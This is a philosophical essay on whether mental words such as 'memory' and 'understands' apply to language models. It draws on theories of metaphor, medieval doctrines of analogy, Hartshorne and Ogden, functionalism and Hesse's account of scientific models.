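A term can mislead in this way only if its wider meaning is false of the system. "Hallucination" is a clear example, because few people who use it would claim that a language model sees things that aren't there. Computer scientists have also used the word inconsistently. In text processing in 1982 it meant a complete misreading that the program gave no sign of, while in image processing it came to mean invented detail that could be useful. "Reasoning" is a less certain example. LaCroix and colleagues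 treat it as an inflated name for producing intermediate text and scoring better on benchmarks, but machines that reach new theorems make it harder to assume that the ordinary meaning is false. Describing the mechanism doesn't settle whether it is false, which needs a separate argument.

### When a technical sense does no harm

There is an obvious reply on behalf of technical definitions, which is that every science has them. In physics, a man who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it, and no one accuses physicists of insulting porters. McDermott expected that people in other fields would turn out to have faults as bad as those of AI researchers. (The philosopher Carrie Figdor doubts that biologists who write that plants decide have given the verb a technical sense at all.)

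LaCroix and colleagues accept much of this reply. They cite the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific replacement for an everyday concept should be exact, fruitful, simple and similar to the original. The formal definition of memory meets the first three criteria very well and the last moderately well, since it keeps the influence of the past and drops nearly everything else. Borrowed words can be fruitful. Research on how animals learn from rewards influenced a family of learning algorithms, and these gave neuroscientists an account of certain dopamine neurons, whose activity reflects the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got.

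The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that Carnap's method only changes the subject. This is fair when someone asks whether a thermostat remembers last winter and is given two functions as the answer, but not when an engineer has stated the definition beforehand and draws no conclusion that goes beyond it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra took a harder line in *On anthropomorphism in science*, arguing that once we describe a thing in human terms, we lose control over which human connotations those terms bring. A definition restores that control, but only for people who know it and keep to it.

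Specialists usually know the technical definitions of the words they use. In a passage that LaCroix and colleagues quote, Rainer Rehak, who studies the language of computing, allows that "no harm is done" when AI experts talk among themselves. Problems start when the words reach people who don't know the definitions. Making Science Public's *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* gives an example of a harmless double meaning. Workmen were about to take an academic's office door off its hinges while her coat was still hanging on it, and she asked them to wait while she took her clothes off. Everyone there could see both meanings, so they just laughed. The post contrasts this with cases where one side has more power or knowledge than the other and can use a double meaning to deceive.

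LaCroix and colleagues argue that declaring a technical sense does not make it harmless. In their view, scare quotes, caveats and footnotes do not excuse a writer who can foresee that the public will take the word in its everyday sense, and they would prefer plain technical terms. But a new term can introduce a mental word that the old one did not have. One proposed replacement for "digital twin", a program that imitates a particular person, is "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind".

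Stating that a word is being used in a technical sense matters more for some machines than for others. A laptop's "memory" needs no such explanation, because nobody expects a laptop to be reminded of anything. People may well expect this of a chatbot that greets them by name, and few of them will have read a footnote defining the term.

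## What a metaphor can say about a machine

A customer phones about a missing parcel, and the shop assistant says, "The program is searching its memory." The customer follows the remark easily, even if they have never seen a technical definition of "memory", perhaps by thinking of someone trying to recall a name. If the remark is a metaphor, it isn't obvious whether the assistant has told the customer anything about the program or only offered an image. The same doubt applies to "the model understands", which people often call a metaphor when they would rather not call it true or false.

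### Whether a metaphor has a meaning of its own

In *More about metaphor*, the philosopher Max Black (1977) defends an "interaction view". On this view, a metaphor has a primary subject, which the speaker is talking about, and a secondary subject, which comes with a system of implications. The hearer looks for implications that could fit the primary subject, and so emphasizes some of its features and plays down others. Traditional theories instead treated metaphor as decoration, which a speaker uses either to replace a literal sentence that would have done or to shorten a comparison by leaving out "like".

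Black's example is "Marriage is a zero-sum game." In such a game, two opponents compete and each can win only what the other loses. The hearer constructs a parallel account in which marriage is a long struggle between two people, each of whom gains power, money or satisfaction only at the other's expense. The number of players matches exactly, but a struggle is only similar to a contest, and gains and losses in a marriage are rarely scored. Black adds that the metaphor may also change how the hearer thinks about games. Similarly, people have begun to describe themselves in the vocabulary of AI. Mollema and Wachter (2025), in *i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u*, ask whether that is metaphor or a redesign of our concepts.

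Black thinks a strong metaphor gives an insight that no literal paraphrase can replace, because a paraphrase lists the metaphor's implications without showing their relative importance. But he denies that strong metaphors are true or false. If someone calls Richard Nixon "an image surrounding a vacuum", it would be inept to ask how they had checked. Black compares such a metaphor to a map, which can represent a place well or badly without being a list of statements about it.

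Donald Davidson (1978), in *What Metaphors Mean*, accepts most of what Black says about the effects of metaphor but denies that a special meaning produces them. He holds that the words in a metaphor have only their literal meanings. If a metaphor gave its words a wider meaning, he argues, then "to make a metaphor is to murder it". For example, if "memory" took on a wider meaning whenever somebody applied it to a program, programs would have memories in that sense, and the assistant's sentence would be plainly true instead of metaphorical.

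Dead metaphors provide another argument that living ones have no second meaning. If a living metaphor had one, we could find it by looking at what the phrase means once the metaphor has died. "He was burned up" now means only that he was very angry. When the phrase was fresh, it made people picture smoke coming out of his ears, and that image is not in any dictionary entry for the dead phrase. Davidson also points out that nobody can finish listing what a good metaphor makes us notice. Much of what we notice is not a fact. For example, someone who sees the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck has not learned a fact by doing so.

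If Davidson is right, the assistant's remark, taken as a metaphor, is false, and any use it has comes from what it leads the customer to notice. He still thinks metaphor is legitimate in science and law. Black can reply that he never meant that the words' dictionary meanings change, only what speaker and hearer understand by them on one occasion. But Davidson also denies that a metaphor has any definite content that the speaker wants to convey and the hearer has to grasp.

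Elisabeth Camp (2008), in *Showing, Telling and Seeing*, answers this denial with a biblical story. King David sleeps with Bathsheba and then sends her husband, Uriah, to die in battle. The prophet Nathan tells David about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb. David is enraged at the rich man, and Nathan says, "Thou art the man." If Nathan had told the story and merely remarked how sad it was about Uriah, he would have given a hint that he could disown. With his last line he accuses the king, which is far more dangerous, and becomes answerable for the accusation. Metaphorical questions and requests likewise call for answers and action.

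Camp has to answer Davidson's point that a paraphrase of a metaphor has no end. Camp (2006) replies in *Metaphor and That Certain 'Je Ne Sais Quoi'* that the same is true of much literal talk. Nobody can say exactly what "He's a politician's politician" means, but we don't conclude that the speaker claimed nothing. Camp also separates the claim a speaker makes with a metaphor from the perspective the speaker offers. The claim may be vague, but the facts can confirm or refute it. The perspective is a way of organizing one's thoughts about the subject, which isn't the sort of thing that can be true. Black and Davidson are right that a paraphrase leaves out the perspective, but the perspective was never part of the claim.

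Davidson's defenders can answer that Camp has explained too little. Stainton (2003), in *Speaker Meaning and Davidson on Metaphor*, stresses that Davidson rejected rival views partly because they failed to explain how metaphor differs from literal speech, and people make claims with both. But Camp does have an explanation, which is that a metaphor depends on a gap people can feel between what the speaker says and what the speaker means, and that what is said serves as a way of thinking about what is meant. The gap also leaves the speaker some room for denial. Nathan could have protested, however brazenly, that he only meant David was rich and had many visitors.

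Camp's account seems better for talk about machines. If the program had crashed a minute earlier and the assistant knew it, the customer could fairly complain of having been misled, and it would be a poor excuse for the assistant to say that it was only offering a picture.

### Searching its memory, step by step

To say what the assistant claimed, we need to know how a hearer applies what they know about human memory to a program. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory describes this process. On hearing "the motor complained", people compare a complaining person with a motor and work out a meaning on the spot, rather than looking up a second meaning of "complain".

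The first step is to align the two domains, pairing each item in one with a single item in the other so that the relations between them match as well as possible. The customer knows how people recall names and has a rough idea of how a shop keeps orders:

| A person recalling a name | The program finding an order |
|---|---|
| The face that prompts the search | The surname typed by the assistant |
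| Everything the person has learned | All the stored orders |
| The name | The missing parcel's order |
| The face leads to the name | The surname leads to the order |

The second step is to carry over relations, giving preference to those that other relations connect into a system. In both domains the search succeeds because the cue fits the thing sought, which we can write as a relation between two relations:

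CAUSES [ FITS (cue, item), FINDS (search, item) ]

This connection yields new expectations about the program. People sometimes can't recall a name they know until another cue, such as the party where they met the person, brings it back. Similarly, the program may fail to find a stored order with one cue but find it with another. A customer who suggests trying the order number, in case someone misspelled the surname, has drawn a correct and useful conclusion from the metaphor.

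The third step is to drop surface attributes, the features that belong to one item by itself. The person may be tall and frowning, and the brain is soft and grey, but these features have no role in how the search works, so nobody expects the program to share them. Gentner's best-known example compares an atom with the solar system. The sun's attraction and the planets' orbits carry over, but the sun's heat and yellow colour do not.

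This step doesn't remove everything specifically human. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue feels that it is close, and the feeling makes them keep trying. The feeling is therefore part of the connected system, not a surface attribute like the frown. A hearer who follows the theory's preference for connected relations has some reason to attribute it to the program, and only facts about the program can show that this is wrong. The program keeps searching until it has checked the records or run out of time. A person may also recall a name an hour after giving up, whereas a program that has reported "no match" and stopped won't find the order later.

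Black's later account is close to Gentner's. He describes the two sets of implications as having the same structure, and calls every metaphor "the tip of a submerged model". He differs mainly in also counting the tone and attitudes that come with the secondary subject. Someone who hears marriage compared to a game may find the comparison cold before drawing any conclusion from it. Similarly, "searching its memory" makes the program sound patient and rather helpful, which a list of relations would leave out.

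### How a metaphor becomes an ordinary sense

When people use the same metaphor often enough, they no longer have to make the comparison. Brian Bowdle and Gentner call this the career of metaphor. In their 2005 account, hearers understand a new metaphor by aligning two domains. Each time they do so with the same word, they pick out much the same shared structure, and eventually they store it as a further sense of the word. They can then place a thing directly in the category that sense names. One sign of the change is that people prefer "X is like a Y" for a fresh comparison and "X is a Y" for an established one, just as they now say that a laptop has a memory rather than something like a memory.

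Flusberg and Matlock (2026), in *Metaphor*, mention "swimming in" debt, which is perhaps halfway between a live metaphor and a dead one. Most people who say it do not picture water, but a cartoonist could easily make them do so. The linguist Cornelia Müller would call such a metaphor sleeping rather than dead, because something can wake it. The metaphor in "muscle", which comes from the Latin for "little mouse", can no longer be woken.

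Davidson would accept that bottles now literally have mouths, though they once had them only metaphorically. He would deny that the new sense is what the old metaphor meant, and he is probably right, because the stored structure leaves out most of what the comparison once brought to mind. This loss is useful when we want a word for machines. People have stopped expecting a computer with a memory to feel nostalgic, and nobody had to forbid the word. "The program is searching its memory" is now hardly a metaphor for an engineer, because "search" and "memory" both have established technical senses, but it may still be one for the customer with the missing parcel.

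But a word can become familiar before people have dropped the implications that don't fit. Shells and Pebbles' *We will know less and less what it means to be human* (2024) argues that this has happened with "learning" and "understanding", which began as metaphors in AI but which researchers and journalists now often mean literally. One of its examples is OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT "can now see, hear, and speak". Neither common use nor a shift from metaphorical to literal use can settle whether a word fits, because speakers may have forgotten to check.

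A product's design can hasten the change. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue that chatbots are designed around a human metaphor, with turn-taking and "thinking" delays borrowed from messaging between friends, and that users often take the metaphor literally. Some then expect empathy that the system cannot dependably provide. They contrast this with a device that makes music to suit a person's dancing. It also runs on a language model, but its designers put it inside a boombox and present it as an object, not a companion. The paper is a proposal for designers and doesn't measure how many users make the mistake.

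### Metaphors that nobody can yet replace

In *Metaphor and theory change*, the philosopher Richard Boyd (1979) argues that a careful speaker cannot always replace a metaphor with a literal claim. He argues that some scientific metaphors, which he calls theory-constitutive, are part of the theory itself, and that scientists use them to fit their language to causes they cannot yet describe.

Camp explains the case with human memory. Suppose a researcher suspects that some particular process makes retrieval work. The researcher cannot define it by what it causes, since that is what the research is meant to discover, and cannot point to it, since it only ever occurs mixed up with many other processes. But the researcher can think of retrieval as opening a computer file, and mean whatever process in the brain corresponds to that. Experiments then rule some similarities in and others out. If all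 goes well, the researcher ends up with a literal description and can throw the metaphor away. (The computer file was itself a metaphor from paper files.)

One objection is that we already have a literal phrase, "the process that causes retrieval in a way analogous, in some relevant respect, to opening a file". Camp agrees that this removes the metaphor. But anyone who wants to know which process the phrase picks out still has to work through the same comparison.

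A more serious objection is that the metaphor may not pick out anything, just as someone who waves at a crowd and says "that guy" has not referred to anyone. Camp replies that a researcher's other beliefs rule out many candidates. The similarity must concern information processing, and neurons must be able to carry out the process. Several processes might still qualify, but scientists have had the same trouble with literal terms such as "heat" and "mass". Or possibly no process qualifies, as when astronomers gave the name Vulcan to a planet inside Mercury's orbit that does not exist. Cummiskey, in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, uses Boyd's idea to explain failures of this kind. The metaphor supplies a sense that limits what the term could refer to, so if nothing fits that sense, the term refers to nothing.

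"Understands" could have this role in the study of language models. A researcher might use it for whatever in a model has the function that understanding has in people, before anyone can describe what that is. This use would be respectable and would also answer McDermott's complaint about wishful names, provided that the researcher says what result would count as not finding it. Boyd's argument alone doesn't justify this use, because it concerns metaphors in relatively mature sciences, where established theory limits what the word could refer to. The study of language models has had little time to establish such limits.

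### Queloz on "understands"

In *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz combines several of these ideas. He proposes that when we say of a language model, "The model understands", we use a metaphor that adapts an old concept to a new kind of thing. On this view, we should take the sentence neither literally nor, in the abstract's words, "as merely loose talk".

Queloz pictures a concept as the knot in a bow tie, joining the conditions for applying it on one side to the consequences we draw on the other. We say that a student understands fractions if she grasps how they are connected, handles new cases and can reduce many examples to a few principles. We then conclude, for example, that we can trust her answers, that she is conscious and that she is responsible for what she does with her knowledge. When we apply the concept in the ordinary way, we draw all the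 consequences for anyone who meets the conditions. Using the word metaphorically unties the knot, so that speakers can ask whether each connection also holds for a model.

Queloz uses this to explain why inflationists and deflationists disagree. Inflationists see that some of the concept's connections hold, such as the one between handling new cases and deserving some trust, and conclude that the concept applies as it stands. Deflationists see that others fail, such as the step to consciousness, and conclude that it doesn't apply at all. According to Queloz, neither side notices that speakers are stretching the concept. This explanation doesn't fit everyone. Masley, who compares "understand" to "lift", has given a reason for rejecting the suggestion that the word is stretched.

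Speakers could keep whichever connections they liked unless something guided the choice. Queloz proposes that the guide is our conceptual needs, meaning our needs for certain ways of thinking. For example, we need to decide when to rely on an answer we cannot check, and the concept of understanding helps us do this with people. A concept suits a situation if it leads us to the conclusions we need to draw there.

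Queloz supports this with his "reintroduction argument". Suppose a critic insists on describing language models only as statistical pattern-matchers. Some pattern-matching picks up accidents of wording, and some follows the real structure of a subject. A hospital buying a model will want to know which kind it is getting. A critic who marks that difference has reintroduced, under another name, the connections that "understands" expressed. This is a good argument that we need the distinction, but it doesn't show that we need the word. The phrase "follows the structure of the subject" marks the distinction too, and nobody would infer consciousness from it.

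Needs also differ between parties. A hospital needs to know how far to trust a model's answers, while the firm selling the model may need the hospital to trust them. More importantly, needing a conclusion does not make it true. Queloz therefore adds a check against what researchers find inside the model, a kind of evidence that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also considers. His example is a network that at first memorizes solved sums and later forms a compact circuit for a general method. If a model works like that, we have grounds for applying the usual inference from "it understands" to "it will handle new cases". We have no such grounds if the model has only memorized answers, even if its test scores are the same.

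Finally, Queloz expects the metaphor to change with use. If speakers keep making the same selection, "understands" may acquire a new ordinary sense for machines. The question of whether AI really understands would then give way to narrower questions about which conclusions hold for which models, and how far.

Queloz describes what the network ends up with as a deeply different form of understanding, one without consciousness. This is hard to reconcile with calling the word a metaphor, because a different form of understanding is still understanding. When we call a rough sea angry, we don't mean that it has a different form of anger. Either Queloz's phrase is itself a metaphor, or Queloz is now asserting that models do understand in some sense.

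### When every good inference is on the list

We can test the proposal by supposing that the sorting is complete. For "The model understands addition", the list of inferences that hold might be:

- It answers correctly sums that its training data did not contain.
- It uses a general method and does not look up stored answers.
- Rewording a sum does not change its answer.
- People can rely on it for further sums of the same kind.

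The list leaves out any feeling of insight and any blame for mistakes. Suppose one speaker says that the model understands addition, using the metaphor to mean only the four points on the list, and another speaker reads the list aloud. They have made the same claim about the model, because the same discoveries would show both to be wrong.

The perspective could still separate them, and Camp's examples show how to tell whether one remains. At a party in Manhattan, "George W. Bush is a primate" is a metaphor and an insult. A primatologist could use the same sentence to begin a long analysis of Bush's foreign policy in terms of dominance and territory. Camp finds that as the analysis goes on, the sentence stops sounding like a metaphor, because what the speaker means now follows from what the words literally say. But if someone says "Jesus was a carpenter" to mean that Jesus made something better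 out of crooked human timber, the sentence remains a metaphor however long they go on, because they are still using one thing to think about another.

"The model understands addition" could be literal or metaphorical. If the four points are all that "understands" ever required, the sentence is literally true, just as "Bush is a primate" is, and listing the inferences has only made this clear. If speakers instead adopt the list as a new sense of the word for machines, the sentence is true in that sense and is no longer a metaphor. It remains a metaphor only if speakers still use a person who understands as a way of thinking about the model, inviting hearers to look for likenesses beyond those on the list.

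A metaphor invites readers to look for further likenesses. This is useful to a researcher, who can test each one, but much less useful on a hospital notice board. A nurse who reads "The model understands drug interactions" may conclude that it would warn of a dangerous dose without being asked, as a pharmacist would. The manager who wrote the notice may have meant only that the model gives correct answers about pairs of drugs it has not met before. Calling the sentence a metaphor would not help the manager, because the nurse would still need to know which likenesses the manager was vouching for. If the manager replies that the model does understand, only not quite as a pharmacist does, the manager is claiming that the word is true of the model in a related sense, and is no longer defending a metaphor.

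## Whether analogy gives a third kind of meaning

The manager's reply is an old one. Medieval theologians called God wise and did not mean it as a metaphor, but they also did not think God was wise in the way a person is. They therefore asked whether a word can be true of two very different things in senses that are neither the same nor unrelated. The same question arises when we use mental words for chatbots.

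### Aquinas's middle way

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas discusses this question in *The Names of God*, a chapter of his *Summa Theologiae*. A word is univocal if it has the same meaning in two uses, and equivocal if its meanings are unrelated, like the two meanings of "bank". Aquinas argues that "wise" cannot be univocal for God and a man. A man's wisdom is distinct from his power and his existence. God, in Aquinas's view, has no parts or separate qualities, so "wise" said of God does not refer to anything distinct from God's power or existence.

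The word cannot be equivocal either. If it were, every argument from the world to God would commit the fallacy of equivocation, as in the argument that banks lend money and the Thames has banks, so the Thames has something that lends money. Aquinas believes that philosophers have proved things about God, so the meanings must be connected. He calls such words analogical and explains them with "healthy". An animal is healthy in the primary sense. Medicine is healthy because it causes that health, and urine is healthy because it is a sign of it. The definitions for medicine and urine both mention the animal's health, so the three meanings are different but related.

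Aquinas sees that this example isn't enough. If "God is good" meant only that God causes good things, we could equally say that God is a body, because God causes bodies. He also rejects the Jewish philosopher Maimonides's view that "God is living" only denies that God is like lifeless things, because people who say it mean more than that. For Aquinas, goodness and life really are in God, in a higher way than in creatures.

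Aquinas separates what a word signifies from how it signifies. "Good" and "living" signify perfections that do not require a body, although we learned the words from creatures that have bodies. "Rock" signifies something material, so God is a rock only metaphorically. Aquinas contrasts analogy with sameness of meaning, not with literal truth, and the philosopher of religion William Alston points out in *Aquinas on Theological Predication* that words like "good" and "living" apply to God literally on this account.

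Someone could defend "The model understands" in the same way, by saying that "understands" signifies something a machine can have, even though we learned the word by applying it to people. But they would have to show this for each word. We can't tell from the word "understand" alone whether consciousness is part of what it signifies or only part of how people happen to understand.

### Attribution and proportionality

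More than two centuries later, the Dominican Thomas de Vio, known as Cajetan, tried to systematize the theory. *The Semantics of Analogy* reads his treatise as an answer to how meanings that are only related can have enough unity to keep an argument valid. Cajetan distinguishes three modes of analogy: inequality, attribution and proportionality. He gives little importance to inequality, in which a word has one definition but applies to better and worse instances, and he considers proportionality the most proper mode.

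In attribution, as with "healthy", one thing has the quality, and we apply the word to other things because of their relation to it. For example, we call a letter thoughtful because a thoughtful person wrote it. If a chatbot understands medicine only in this sense, the understanding belongs to the people who wrote its training text, or to the reader who learns from its answers. Some speakers may mean only this, but the hospital manager was making a claim about the model itself.

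Proportionality compares two relations. Cajetan's example is seeing. The eye presents a visible thing to an animal much as the intellect presents a truth to the mind, and we say "I see" in both cases. For the hospital, the comparison would be:

understanding : pharmacist :: x : model

Here the model itself has x, whatever x is. In an earlier work, Aquinas illustrated this kind of likeness with numbers: 6 is to 3 as 4 is to 2. The comparison is informative because both ratios equal 2, and "double" means exactly the same thing in both cases. If the 4 were missing, we could calculate it. We can't work out x, because the formula for the model doesn't specify the ratio. Suppose we specify it, for example by saying that the pharmacist and the model each use what they have to get new cases right. That description then seems to be true of both in the same sense.

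### Scotus on what an inference needs

The Franciscan John Duns Scotus (1266–1308) had already argued that analogy always rests on a common meaning of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus*, he believed that some words apply to God and creatures with exactly the same meaning, which Aquinas insisted was impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scotus* reports that Scotus's contemporaries mostly argued about which type of analogy was involved in talk about God, and that Scotus recognized his view threatened to "destroy all philosophy", by which he meant Aristotle's.

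Scotus defines univocal meaning by its role in reasoning. A concept is univocal if it is a contradiction to affirm and deny it of the same thing, and if it can connect the two premises of a valid argument, such as this one:

- Whatever understands drug interactions can recognize a dangerous pair it has not met before.
- The model understands drug interactions.
- Therefore, the model can recognize a dangerous pair it has not met before.

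If "understands" changes its meaning between the premises of an argument, the conclusion doesn't follow, however closely the two meanings are related. For example, whatever is healthy has working organs, and this medicine is healthy, but it doesn't follow that the medicine has working organs. Aquinas can't easily dismiss the demand for a common meaning, because he rejected equivocation on the ground that it would ruin proofs.

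*Scotus, Aquinas, & Radical Orthodoxy* explains that "X" and "not X" contradict each other only if X has the same meaning in both. If the AP and Dean Ball use "understand" in related but different senses, they are not contradicting each other.

Scotus also argues that because someone can be certain that God is a being while doubting whether God is finite or infinite, their concept of being must be neutral between the two. In the same way, a customer may be certain that whoever replied in a shop's chat window understood the complaint, but unsure whether it was a person or a program. This argument is weaker, because someone told that there is a bat in the garage may be certain that this is true but unsure whether the bat is an animal or a club, even though no single concept covers both. For the argument to work, the customer has to be certain of more than a word, for instance that the reply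 dealt with the actual complaint.

None of this requires God and creatures to have an ingredient in common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Duns Scotus's claim is about concepts, which can leave out the differences between the things we think of with them. A univocal term can even cover things on opposite sides of a contradiction. Every whole number is either even or not even, and all of them are numbers in the same sense. This answers an objection Scotus reports in *Ordinatio*, that no univocal term can cover such opposites, for example what depends on something else and what doesn't. Likewise, the difference between a living person and a lifeless machine doesn't by itself rule out a common meaning.

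*Cajetan on Scotus on Univocity* (Hochschild 2007) examines how Cajetan developed his theory partly by engaging with these arguments. Cajetan replies directly to Scotus in his treatise, *The Analogy of Names and the Concept of Being*. He holds that a proportional likeness is enough for a valid argument, provided that the conclusion depends only on the respect in which the two things are alike. This sensible rule blocks the inference about the medicine's organs, but to follow it, we need to know how the model and the pharmacist are alike. If we can say how, we seem to have the common concept that Scotus asked for. Otherwise, we don't know whether the inference is safe.

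### Hartshorne's three kinds of term

The American philosopher Charles Hartshorne (1897–2000) tried to keep a place for analogy while granting that it has a literal basis. He sorted the words people apply to God into three groups, and Nobuhara's *Portraying "Authentic Existence" by the Method of Analogy* gives examples of them. Formal terms, such as "relative" and "absolute", are literal. To be relative is to be constituted in some way by relations to things that could have been otherwise, and this is either true of something or not. Symbolic terms, such as "shepherd" and "potter", compare God with one particular sort of thing and amount to metaphors. Analogical terms, such as "know", "love" and "feel", fall between these groups. They are matters of degree, and Hartshorne thought they applied, in suitably different senses, to every individual from an atom to God.

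This depends on his panpsychism, the doctrine that everything is psychic or has a psychic aspect. In *Panpsychism*, Hartshorne (1950) argues that we learn from our senses only where things are and how they move, not what they are, and that the only thing whose nature we know directly is our own experience. To form any idea of what other things are, he argues, we have to extend that experience to them by "an infinitely flexible analogy". He includes memory in the analogy, and suggests that even the series of events that make up a cell or an atom may contain "some bits of memory-echoes".

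This doesn't mean that a laptop remembers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Hartshorne* explains that he attributed feeling only to "concrete singulars", individual things that act as one, and not to everything made of them. He thought it arguable that a tree has less unity than one of its cells. By the same reasoning, a laptop is probably a collection of tiny subjects and not itself a subject, so its electrons might remember something while the laptop remembered nothing. Computing usage is almost the reverse, since it attributes memory to the laptop and not to its electrons.

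### Ogden's objection

The theologian Schubert Ogden, who had studied under Hartshorne, came to think that the middle group was empty. In *The Notebooks of Schubert Ogden*, he asks what remains of "the mere idea of memory" once Hartshorne has freed it from its human limits. It must at least include being related to earlier things that were themselves related to others in the same way. That is a formal idea, which we can state literally. Ogden cannot see what else "memory" could add, except human remembering used as a metaphor, which would make the word a symbol. He thinks that treating this added meaning as a fact about atoms would commit the pathetic fallacy.

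Hartshorne had already accepted this argument's premise. Ogden, in *The Experience of God*, quotes him as writing that in any analogy "some abstract feature or ratio is implied", which is very close to Scotus's view. The engineers' definition of memory, which even a thermostat can meet, suggests that this shared feature may be minimal.

Ogden also objects that, although the distinction between analogy and symbol may be clear enough in itself, nobody could ever know that it applies. Hartshorne had claimed that we get our idea of knowledge partly from a direct awareness of God. If this awareness is dim and wordless, perhaps everyone has it, but it can't show that God is a subject who knows things. If it is conscious knowledge of God as such a subject, it would show this, but it would also mean that everyone who professes not to believe in God is lying, which is not credible.

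Hartshorne's own definitions also cause trouble. He usually limits thinking to human beings, who have language, so "thinking" doesn't apply to all individuals and must be a symbol when he applies it to God. If he widened the meaning until it fitted an atom, Ogden argues, only the word itself would connect that meaning with the God of worship, who loves and judges.

The objection about evidence has less force for machines, because researchers can inspect and test them. The objection about content applies to machines just as much as to atoms. Someone who says a program remembers, in a sense that is neither the engineer's nor metaphorical, needs to say what that sense includes.

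### What Hartshorne gave up

In his reply, published with the essay, Hartshorne concedes that "know" and "conscious" are symbolic when applied to God. He keeps a smaller set of analogical terms, mainly "feeling of feeling" and a sense of the past and the future, and he calls all physical feeling "memory in a generalized sense". He also continued to compare God to a person among other persons and to the soul of a body, though Ogden points out that both comparisons are symbolic by Hartshorne's own test.

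He does not agree that "feeling" is empty. He argues that when I feel pain, I share in feelings that first belonged to the cells of my body, so I directly experience feelings other than my own. He adds that no conceivable mind could observe the total absence of feeling anywhere, and concludes that the idea of such an absence makes no sense.

Nobuhara, who is sympathetic to Hartshorne, treats the literal element as essential to the method. On this account, the influence of the past on the present belongs to a univocal core, and words such as "know" and "love" connect metaphysics with revealed theology. A defender of Hartshorne could therefore say that Ogden has only shown that analogies have a literal foundation, which Hartshorne never denied. That reply is fair, but it leaves open what the analogy adds to the foundation.

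Another problem with the argument about absence is that if no single thing could possibly lack feeling or memory, saying that an electron remembers doesn't distinguish it from any other electron or any cell.

### One function, different realizations

Like Aquinas, Alston (1985) begins *Functionalism and Theological Language* by asking how words taken from our talk about creatures can be true of God if God is radically unlike creatures. His answer draws on functionalism, which defines a mental state by what causes it, how it combines with other states and what it leads to. Similarly, "clock" means a device for telling the time, and it has that same meaning whether the device uses a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water.

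In the same way, to want something is, roughly, to be in a state that tends to make one do whatever one believes will bring it about. This definition doesn't mention neurons, or even a body. God could satisfy it in a way we can't imagine, and "wants" would still be literally true of both God and us, though we would differ greatly in how we realize the function.

This offers a way out of Ogden's dilemma, because a functional concept can be more than bare structure without being a metaphor. A functional definition of memory might require that an event leaves a lasting state in a system, and that the system can use this state when it is relevant to the task and combine it with other information for different purposes. The thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because its one bit only ever controls the heater. People do meet it, and we can investigate whether a particular program does.

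Somebody still has to decide how much the function includes. If it includes blushing at the memory of a foolish remark, only people remember, and if it includes too little, thermostats remember too. Functional definitions are least convincing for feeling, Hartshorne's favourite term, since we could apparently describe everything that pain does without mentioning that it hurts. They also don't suit the God of Aquinas, who has no separate states that could combine. Alston accepts that God is bodiless, infinite and outside time, but not that God is as simple as Aquinas thought.

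If Alston is right, a word can have a meaning between the purely formal one and the full human one without that being a third kind of meaning. The functional sense is an ordinary literal sense, though a rather abstract one, and Scotus could have accepted it as univocal.

### Sorting the likenesses

To write such a definition, we need to know which likenesses hold. Structure-mapping describes how a hearer finds likenesses, but the philosopher of science Mary Hesse described a way to keep track of which ones hold up in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her main example compares a gas to a collection of moving billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the features that we know the two share, such as motion and impact. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the colours of the balls. The neutral analogy consists of the features that we don't yet know to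 be shared or different, and Hesse valued these most because they suggest what to test next.

For human memory and the memory of an ordinary computer, the columns might begin like this:

| Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier event leaves a lasting change that can affect later behaviour. | Recalling an event can alter a person's memory of it, but reading a file normally leaves its contents as they were. | Do people lose a memory itself, or only the means of finding it? |
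| Part of an item can be enough to find the rest. | People often fill gaps with what they would expect, but a disk returns the data it holds. | Do people forget things because they are unlikely to need them again? |
| Damage can destroy some items and spare others. | People can recall an event as something they lived through, but a disk has lived through nothing. | Does sleep reorganize memories in the way that a program reorganizes files? |

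The questions in the neutral column come from things that computers do. Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in an index, and the data stay on the disk until something overwrites them. A cache, a small, fast store, often discards whatever the computer has gone longest without using, because the computer is less likely to need it soon. Engineers know how these mechanisms work, so the questions are open mainly because of what we don't know about people. With a language model, there is also a great deal we don't know about the machine, so the column would be much longer.

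Many shared features don't justify every further inference. Hesse requires that the features be causally connected in the case we know, and that no essential part of this connection belong to the negative analogy, the known differences between the two cases. A witness who remembers the date of a wedding may well remember the weather too, because she took in both on the same day. But we have no reason to expect that a server that stores the date also stores the weather, because storing one does not store the other.

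### What a defender would have to show

As research goes on, entries move from the neutral column to the positive column, if they are features we can state literally, or to the negative column, if they can support a metaphor at most. Anyone who believes in a third kind of meaning has to show that a real likeness can fit neither of these columns and still support inferences, although nobody can state it as a common feature.

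Scotus and Ogden may be wrong to assume that every likeness rests on a feature we could state. Orange looks more like red than blue does, and people can see this without being able to name anything that orange and red have in common. But we can look at both colours, whereas nobody can compare an atom's feeling with their own. Hartshorne had to infer the atom's feeling from his own. Without some independent knowledge of both things being compared, a defender of analogy is left with what Chow, in a dissertation on analogy and God, lists as "unspecified similarity claims".

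Suppose two models do equally well on every feature that anyone has thought to list, but pharmacists who have worked with both say that one is more like a colleague who understands. If that model then did better on cases nobody had foreseen, this would suggest that the pharmacists had noticed a likeness that was not yet on the list. Researchers would look for the feature behind it, and if they found one, "understands" could have a literal meaning. The defender of an analogical meaning for "The model understands" would have a good case only if the search kept failing while the pharmacists' judgements kept proving right.

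## Extending the literal sense beyond humans

Biologists write in research journals that fruit flies make decisions, slime moulds have preferences and bacteria converse. If they use these verbs in the same sense as we do for people, their sentences can be true without any special analogical meaning. Carrie Figdor defends this reading in her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018) and calls it Literalism in *The Problem*, the first of four posts about the book. On this view, "decide" has the same meaning for a fly as for a person, and refers to the same capacity in both.

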